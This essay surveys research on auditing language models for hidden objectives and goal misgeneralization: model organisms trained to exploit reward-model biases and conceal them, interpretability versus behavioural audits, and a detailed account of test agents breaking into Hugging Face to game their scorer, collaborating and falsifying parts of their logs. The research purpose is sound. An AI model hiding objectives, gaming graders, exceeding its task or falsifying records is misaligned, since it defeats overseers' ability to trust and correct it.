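Goal misgeneralization concerns the goals a model learns in training, which researchers usually don't know. One way to test a method for finding these goals is to try it on a model trained to have a known goal.

In an early attempt, Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, trained classifiers to recognize goal-directedness in general. They scored a policy *π* by comparing two ways of generating policies:

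*G(π) = P(π | chosen to do well on a random reward) / P(π | chosen at random)*

If the two ways of generating policies are equally common and a classifier gives a policy *π* an 80% chance of coming from the first, *π* gets a goal-directedness score of 0.8/0.2, or 4. In small artificial environments, the most informative feature was whether the policy stayed in the same state. Policies that the classifier rated as more goal-directed stayed in the same state less often and passed through states with more options for where to go next.

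Xu and Rivera then fine-tuned copies of Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on mathematics problems. Some copies learned from one random token, or piece of text, in each example, and others from every token. They meant this to resemble the difference between rare and frequent rewards, since an agent with rare rewards has to look further ahead. A classifier trained on the copies' activations could also rank copies trained on other problems by how sparse their training signal had been. The activations evidently contained some information about the training method, but a model can learn from one token at a time without planning ahead, so the classifier may have detected something unrelated to goals.

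*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) came much closer by training a model to seek high scores from reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and repeats it with Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Further training rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of these biases, while the researchers held back the other five. Finally, the model learned to conceal this behavior.

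In the replication, the reward stage also made the model exploit the held-back biases more often. Adding chocolate, writing unnecessary decimals and recommending films have little in common except that, according to the documents, reward models score them highly. This generalization is good behavioural evidence of an objective rather than a list of separate habits. A version that only imitated high-scoring answers didn't generalize this way. Neither version is a case of goal misgeneralization, because the training deliberately rewarded the unwanted objective.

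### What the auditors found

Marks and colleagues gave their model to four teams that didn't know its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the objective.

That result alone can't show how much the model's internals contributed, because its outputs and training data also contained clues. Something about reward-model biases appeared in 1.2% of samples when auditors had the model write the user's next message instead of its own, and in 11.4% when they had it continue a third-person description of the assistant. Even at 1.2%, a hundred independent samples would have about a 70% chance of including a clue, although an auditor would have to recognize it. Both techniques almost entirely failed on the replication.

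Asking the model directly is no more reliable. In *Split Personality Training* (2026), the replicated model never admitted to exploiting its reward under a simple baseline audit. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports the opposite error. The ordinary Llama model, which had no such training, falsely confessed on 4 of 22 questions, and its false claims included having a hidden objective.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues examined the replicated model with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of many features, only a few of them active at once. They found a feature that was active when the model quoted a country's population in brackets, added needless decimals or told users to vote. It was also active on the invented documents, which suggests that the model had connected these separate behaviours with what it had read about reward models. But the feature also responded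 to chemistry and other technical text, and the researchers already knew what they were looking for when they found it. They say they are unsure whether it would have helped an auditor who didn't know.

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) goes further by editing features. It used small add-ons to train hidden objectives into two models. One objective was to promote an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse, and some of the features the study found were most active on text that named the dessert. Suppressing the identified features reduced the planted behaviour from 100% of cases to none and left the controls unchanged. This shows that the behaviour depended on those features. But as with the agent that was blind to buzzsaws, the objective itself may have survived the edit, because a model that could no longer represent the dessert would also stop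 promoting it.

Human teams can play an auditing game only once, because they then know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that can repeat the game many times. A single agent found the objective of Marks and colleagues' model in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on early hypotheses, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to success. The agents may do worse on an unfamiliar model, because Anthropic used this game while developing them.

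Searching the training data helps auditors greatly when the data include documents that describe the objective. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) tested auditing without this access. Its method uses two copies of a language model. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Both are trained to reduce the reconstruction error, so a description that leaves out useful information should score worse. Auditing agents with these descriptions identified the cause of a model's odd behaviour more often than agents with other tools, and could succeed without the model's training data. Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, puts their success rate at 12–15%, which is four to five times that of the alternatives but still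 means that most audits failed.

The descriptions can also be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they sometimes contain invented details, such as the name of a king, even when they get the theme right. Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee a more useful description. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that every auditing skill they tested improved early in training, but that longer training could make some worse.

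A related tool, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) discusses the risk that an oracle will reconstruct the nearby text and answer from that. It also notes that auditors looking for an unknown objective have no examples of it to check the oracle against. They can at least start with the oracle's most confident answers. In tests with a secret word, the oracle was more confident in a correct answer than in an incorrect one at least 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

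Some methods fall between reading activations and watching behaviour. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that a model gives to possible next words before and after fine-tuning. On the replicated model, words such as "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language, pointed to at least a third of the 52 biases. The comparison uses only the two models' outputs, but it requires a copy of the model from before it was trained on the objective.

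### When internals help and when they mislead

The audits so far mostly concern one objective, but Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these behaviours resemble goals, such as making users emotionally attached or favouring Russia's interests. Others, such as becoming steadily more cheerful, are closer to habits.

An AI agent investigated each model by chatting with it and usually using one other tool, then made ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The most effective tools had another language model write many varied prompts, so the agent could see the audited model's response to each.

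| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many prompts, target continues plain text | 58.0% |
| Many prompts, target writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Many prompts, auditor writes the start of the target's answer | 51.6% |
| Steering vector for honesty | 22.3% |

The value of internal tools depended on how the models had been trained. Some models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, then learned to hide it by imitating evasive answers. Internal tools raised the average audit success rate on these models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but made little difference on models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations. When training had also penalized confessions, audits with internal tools did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than audits using ordinary chat.

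In the researchers' cases, the same kind of tool could help or mislead. One model was sceptical of AI regulation only when the conversation turned to particular laws. Using ordinary chat, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 audits. With a sparse autoencoder, it noticed features related to regulation, asked about regulation, and succeeded in 8. Yet it succeeded in 15 with varied prompts, so the information was available without looking inside the model. In another model, which cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder picked out features for the format of programming problems, but the agents failed to work out what those features meant. Steering a model towards honesty often made it admit to faults it didn't have, so the agents followed false leads.

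A tool that reads a model's internals can seem useful merely because nobody asked the model the right question. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by varying whether and how they trained models to explain themselves. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by known rules. In one scenario, a model might defy its overseers when oversight was low, logging was off and the estimated risk was high. Some models learned to explain their rule correctly, some learned to give a confident but false explanation, and some received no training in explaining it.

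The auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. Let *D* be those decisions, *V* the model's explanation and *W* the output of an internal tool. Zhong and colleagues prove that the most accurate possible predictions satisfy

*0 ≤ Acc(D, V, W) − Acc(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))*

where *X* is a new case, *Y* is the model's decision on it, and *I* is the information that *W* adds about that decision when the auditor already has everything else. If it adds 0.02 nats, a unit of information, accuracy can rise by at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. If it adds nothing, accuracy can't rise at all, however revealing the tool's output may look.

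When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they gave false explanations or none, the best internal tools, which used gradients, improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Gradients measure how much the decision would change if part of the input changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders and several other methods gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that these methods mostly detected which facts were in the input and what their values were, whereas gradients tracked which facts affected the decision.

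The same difficulty arose with channel 55 and the decoded grid. The rules in *Pando* were simple, and a decision rule isn't necessarily a goal. The models also had only 2 billion parameters, so the numbers may not carry over to larger ones.

Other comparisons also give mixed results. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tested audits of models with planted medical biases. All three internal methods helped auditors find biases about race, but steering lowered their recovery of biases about age by 0.21. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that such results vary with how researchers planted the behaviour, and that it is unclear whether they apply to behaviour that arises naturally. Goal misgeneralization arises naturally, so if narrow training leaves unusually clear traces, these audits could overstate how much internal tools would reveal about it. Audits could understate this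 if the models were trained specifically to hide their objectives.

### Internals in the audits of released models

Developers also use interpretability tools on models that have no planted objective. Anthropic experimented with activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and other such tools when assessing the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6, according to the system card that reports the model's safety tests.

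An early version of one language model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' descriptions of the model's internals suggested that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led them to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers, and that data confirmed the cause. The internal evidence pointed to a mistaken belief about the user rather than an unwanted goal.

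A model's belief that it is being tested matters for diagnosing its goals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases where Opus 4.6 appeared to suspect it was being tested but didn't write this down. Dubach reports signs of suspicion in 26% of transcripts from SWE-bench, a programming test, and in less than 1% of real conversations. Since nobody can observe the belief directly, the researchers checked their measure by making test prompts more realistic, and the signs became less common.

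Anthropic also inhibited the representations associated with being tested. According to the system card, as quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, this modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, and had limited effects on other evaluations. The model may have behaved better before the change because it detected a test, in which case ordinary tests make it look safer than it is. The card also suggests that checking for a test may be part of how the model recognizes misuse, including with real users. If so, the inhibition removed a safeguard that would normally work.

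Edits to a model's internals can change its harmful behaviour without altering anything that looks like a goal or a belief. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, adding positive-emotion vectors made the model take more destructive actions, and adding negative-emotion vectors made it take fewer.

Reading what a model writes can't fully replace these methods. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of a later model's card, objects that monitoring written reasoning misses any reasoning the model doesn't write down. It also argues that the card's estimate of how often the model suspects it is being tested is too low, and notes that most of the AI evaluators came from the same family as the model they judged, so their agreement may partly reflect shared assumptions.

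## How to weigh internal evidence against behavioural tests

In the audits of language models, internal tools sometimes helped and sometimes misled, and a better set of prompts often uncovered the same behaviour. The audits don't show what internal evidence could add if the behavioural tests were perfect, but an artificial case isolates that question.

### Two networks that behave alike

Imagine two networks, A and B, that each control a mouse. Their weights are fixed, they have no memory, and they choose the same move for every picture they could ever receive. At a decision square, each network ends its computation by adding three activations:

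*output = h₁ + h₂ + h₃*

A positive output sends the mouse towards the cheese and a negative one towards the corner. In network A, *h₁* is 2 and the other two activations are always 0. In network B, *h₁* is also 2, but *h₂* is −3, which pulls the mouse towards the corner, and *h₃* is +3, which cancels that pull. Both outputs are therefore 2, and both mice go to the cheese. In any other maze, *h₃* still takes the opposite value to *h₂*.

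No environment intervention can separate these networks. In causal inference, researchers write do(*X* = *x*) for an experiment that sets *X* to *x*, as opposed to merely observing that *X* is *x*. If *M* is the maze and *a* is a move, then for every maze *m*

*P_A(a | do(M = m)) = P_B(a | do(M = m))*

In words, when a researcher puts both mice in the same maze, each move is equally likely for both, whichever maze the researcher picks. An activation intervention sets something inside the network as well. For some mazes,

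*P_A(a | do(M = m, H₃ = 0)) ≠ P_B(a | do(M = m, H₃ = 0))*

Here the researcher chooses the maze and also holds the third activation at 0. Network A's output is still 2, so its mouse goes to the cheese. Network B's output falls to −1, and its mouse goes to the corner.

In ordinary misgeneralization, as Shah and colleagues describe it, networks that do equally well in training behave differently after a distribution shift. Networks A and B always behave the same way, even after a shift. Judged by behaviour, they have the same goal, but internally B has a pull towards the corner that A lacks. It is debatable whether a pull that never affects a move counts as a goal.

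### When a hidden difference matters

The difference can matter if someone later changes the networks. Suppose developers train both on a new task, and this shrinks the weight on the third activation from 1 to *w*. Network B's output becomes 2 − 3 + 3*w*, which is negative once *w* is below 1/3. Its mouse then runs to the corner, while network A's output remains 2 whatever *w* is. Deleting the third connection to make the networks smaller would have the same effect. Maze tests run before either change could not have revealed that the networks would behave differently after it.

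The behavioural view can partly account for the difference, because Shah and colleagues count a model as capable of whatever quick tuning could make it do. Changing one weight turns B into a corner-seeker, whereas A would have to learn the behaviour. On this view, the two networks have the same goals but different capabilities. Researchers could discover this without inspecting activations by retraining copies of both networks and watching the mice, but they would have to guess which retraining to try.

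Some agents keep learning as they act, so their behaviour can change after it has been tested. Shah and colleagues trained one such agent with rewards for chopping trees. Trees grew back faster when more of them were standing, so the best policy was to chop sparingly when few were left. At first the agent was so bad at chopping that any improvement increased its reward. Its behaviour then fitted both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible", so tests at that stage would have revealed little about how it would act once skilled. When it did become skilled, it cut down every tree in most of its environments and earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to chop sustainably.

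If networks A and B never change, the difference between them has no effect on anything the mice do. A researcher who had tested every possible input would learn nothing more about the mice's behaviour from the activations. Internals can help predict what an unchanged network will do only because, in practice, tests cover a small share of any real system's inputs.

### Whether edits are behavioural tests in disguise

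A proponent of the behavioural view could object that the case for internal evidence is circular. Researchers knew that editing channel 55 had retargeted the mouse because they saw it change course. In the artificial case, network B's cancelled pull can be seen only when the mouse runs to the corner. If researchers can verify an edit only by watching behaviour, internal evidence may just be indirect behavioural evidence.

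Tests without edits can't always replace edits, even though researchers judge edits by behaviour. An edit lets researchers observe behaviour in circumstances that nobody could create without access to the network. A single edit distinguishes A from B, which even an observer with complete control over the environment, like the one in Amin and Singh's theorem, could not do.

Internal evidence may also predict behaviour that nobody has observed yet. The probes of the Sokoban agent did this on a small scale by decoding moves the agent had not yet made. Whether this works in general is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between methods.

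*Would this change your answer?* tests whether tools that read language models' activations help predict how edits to a prompt will change a model's behaviour. The researchers first collected unexpected behaviour from ordinary transcripts, such as a coding mistake that a model made because a function's parameter names were misleading. They then edited the prompts, sampled 30 responses to each version, and recorded whether the behaviour became more or less common. Finally, they asked another language model to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour, giving it either the transcript alone or the transcript and up to five readings from an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a tool that describes activations in words.

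None of the tools improved the predictions, and this held for two target models and three families of predictors. Some readings helped. In the coding example, one described the model as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which pointed to the misleading names. But other readings missed the relevant information or misled the predictor. Most of them described a feature of the prompt and the model's behaviour, both already visible in the transcript, without indicating that one caused the other.

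The researchers caution that most of these behaviours were simple, and that a model might represent more sophisticated ones, such as trying to fool a grader, more distinctly. The result weakens the claim that current readings can predict untested behaviour, and the researchers recommend treating causal claims based on such readings as suggestive until an experiment confirms them. It doesn't weaken the argument that edits add to the possible interventions, because the tools only read activations, while an edit such as holding *h₃* at 0 tests causation directly.

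### How far a probe should change someone's mind

An imperfect reading can still be evidence, and Bayes' rule shows how much. Suppose a mouse's behaviour so far fits "cheese" and "corner" equally well, so the odds are even. Researchers have a probe that fires with probability 0.8 if the mouse seeks the corner and 0.3 if it seeks the cheese. When it fires, they should multiply the odds on the corner by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. The probability that the mouse seeks the corner becomes

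*0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3) ≈ 73%*

If the probe doesn't fire, the corresponding figures are 0.2 and 0.7, and the probability falls to about 22%.

| Probe fires if the goal is the corner | Probe fires if the goal is the cheese | Probability of "corner" after it fires |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 94% |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 73% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 55% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 50% |

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the first two columns. A probe that fires equally often under both goals doesn't change the odds, however accurately it detects its feature. In *High-level interpretability*, for instance, finding a representation of the top-right corner in a network was no evidence that the mouse was heading there, because even the network with random weights tracked that location.

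A good behavioural test can be stronger evidence than the probe in this example. In the earlier example of ten choices, one turn at a decision square multiplied the odds by 9. Two independent readings from the probe would multiply them by only about 7. Two probes that rely on the same activations wouldn't give independent readings, so the second would add little. *Why did my model do that?*, which describes investigations of language models' motives, recommends combining methods whose errors are unrelated, because investigators often have no known answer to check against.

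Researchers also need to estimate the probabilities 0.8 and 0.3. They could do this on networks whose goals they already know, either from extensive behavioural tests or because they planted the goals, but the estimates may not hold elsewhere. Friedman and Duede describe a probe that learned to separate true from false affirmative sentences but failed on negated ones. Suppose the maze probe's rates shift to 0.6 and 0.5 in unfamiliar mazes. The correct probability after it fires is then 55%, but researchers still using the old rates would report 73%.

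### When behaviour and internals agree or conflict

If the mouse goes to the cheese in every test and researchers find nothing in its network that favours the corner, they can reasonably rely on the mouse in similar mazes and, with less confidence, in somewhat different ones. How much the internal search adds depends on how likely it was to detect a corner-seeking mechanism if there was one. If the search would have missed such a mechanism half the time, finding nothing only halves the odds that the network has one.

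A worrying internal reading is harder to interpret when the mouse has passed every test. Suppose one network in a hundred has learned to seek the corner in some untested mazes. If the probe with rates of 0.8 and 0.3 fires, the probability that this network is one of them rises from 1% to only 2.6%, because harmless networks are far more common and produce most of the alarms. That would justify further tests in the kinds of maze that the reading suggests, but not discarding the network. When the possible harm is very large, 2.6% could also be a good reason to delay using a system.

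The opposite conflict arises when behaviour is worrying and the internals look harmless. A mouse that misses the cheese has failed regardless of its internals, so developers should stop relying on it in such mazes while they look for the cause, without assuming that the cause is an unwanted goal. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* says that a model may do something bad for benign reasons, and that researchers who have looked into worrying behaviour have mostly found such reasons. In one case from *Why did my model do that?*, the language model DeepSeek R1 had deceived someone to be consistent with its own past. The investigators discovered this without examining any activations.

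Developers can also test a reassuring interpretation of a model's activations. Suppose a model has bypassed a restriction, and its activations suggest that it considered this legitimate. *Would this change your answer?* points out that this is reassuring only because it implies that the model would not have bypassed the restriction if it had believed that doing so was illegitimate. Developers could tell the model clearly that the bypass is forbidden and see whether it stops.

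Developers have the best grounds for restricting or retraining a system when its behaviour and internals both look worrying. But the two pieces of evidence must be independent. A researcher who has watched a mouse run to the corner may be quick to label an active channel a "corner channel". That label would count for more if it came from someone who hadn't seen the runs, or if it correctly predicted failures in new mazes.

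### Convincing other people

Developers who find something worrying inside a well-behaved system may need to persuade others to act on it. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that internal evidence alone is unlikely to persuade them.

Suppose developers have trained an addition to a model to report honestly what the model predicts will happen. It reports that a proposed action would have very bad consequences, and that this is unlikely to be an accident. People can't see how the action would cause harm, even after someone explains it. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, doubts that this unusually favourable case would persuade decision-makers to do anything costly, such as withdrawing the model, even if the method had excellent theoretical and experimental support. It expects that convincing evidence will have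 to rest at least partly on behaviour that many people can understand.

This claim is about what persuades people, and both it and the report about the model could be correct. In the Bayesian example, the probability that the mouse seeks the corner is 73% whether or not a company's board understands probes. Behaviour can also persuade people of something false. Redwood Research warns that researchers who search hard enough for a damning input might be able to make any model look misaligned.

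Still, people may have good reason to distrust internal evidence, because they can see for themselves that a mouse has run to the corner but have to trust that a probe works. Researchers earn that trust mainly by showing that the probe's readings match behaviour. Redwood Research accepts that internal evidence could be sufficient with fairly direct behavioural support, for example if a system's decoded reasoning looked malign and predicted what the system did. Redwood's argument therefore applies most strongly to readings that nobody has connected with behaviour, which are also the ones most likely to be wrong.

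Redwood Research also thinks that internal evidence can be useful even if it doesn't convince everyone. It could help researchers find an input on which the system does something plainly bad. If a system had sabotaged a research project, internal evidence could help show whether the sabotage came from dangerous misalignment. Developers who believed the evidence could tighten their safeguards and use a reliable detector to check whether a proposed remedy works.

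None of this helps much if a system's harmful actions are too subtle for people to understand, even with other AI systems explaining them. Even correct internal evidence might then fail to prompt a strong response.

### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI initially reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the tasks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, believed this too until she helped investigate the incident, as she recounts in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026).

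Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded instead that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by a desire to understand the program that would score their work, in the hope of tricking it.

The break-in alone fits both motives, just as running to the top right of the training mazes fits both seeking the cheese and seeking the corner. The agents' earlier behaviour is more informative. They had already found a way to produce the answer to any of their tasks, so an agent that only wanted answers had no reason to continue. Cotra told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that the agents kept working together after finding the answers and turned to the scoring system.

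The agents' written reasoning shows that they believed the scorer would examine how they had obtained an answer and fail them if they had cheated. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and the agents could simply have submitted their answers. It would have been hard to tell from behaviour alone why they wanted information they didn't need. Knowing about their false belief, we can understand the attack as an attempt to get a passing score.

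It was less useful for ranking the motives. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. The classifiers found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and an interest in solutions or records of other attempts in 89, so at least 86 had both. They judged the scorer to be the primary motive for around 60% and solutions or records for roughly 30%. The investigators say these two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent could want the records for some purpose other than copying a solution. They also say they had no time to check the classifications in detail. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and just hoped to find something interesting.

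In the same sample, 21 agents expressed a wish to help other agents or the group. This wish could be a goal of its own, but an OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, so some may have treated other agents' requests as instructions.

There are further reasons for caution. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read over a thousand very long transcripts. The model often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about, and copies of it made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. Some agents had also falsified small parts of the record of their actions. The investigators saw no similar interest among the agents in falsifying their written reasoning, which makes the reasoning more credible but doesn't show that it was complete.

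There is good evidence that the agents as a group had goals beyond the answers. The evidence is weaker on the proportions, and weaker still on any particular agent's main goal.

An experiment could have tested the explanation. *Why did my model do that?* reports that changing a model's prompt or environment was by far the most effective way to check a hypothesis about its motives. Researchers could tell new copies of the agents that the scorer looks only at the final answer. Copies that wanted only a passing score should then submit the answer and stop, while copies that also wanted other agents' solutions, or were curious about the scorer for its own sake, might carry on. The result would need careful interpretation, because telling the agents this could also suggest that cheating was acceptable.

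Wijk and colleagues could not run this experiment on the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. They worked from messages and transcripts, so their finding doesn't depend on interpreting activations. Interpreting activations might have helped separate the two main motives, but researchers would first have needed to show, on cases with known answers, that their method could distinguish an interest in the scorer from an interest in solutions.

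Even a complete account of the motive would not establish goal misgeneralization. The agents had instructions to solve each task in one specified way, and many acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. They were evidently pursuing something other than what they had been instructed to do. This could be goal misgeneralization if their training had rewarded only legitimate solutions, but if it had also rewarded successful cheating, the reward was at fault. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, and settling that would require records of what the training rewarded.
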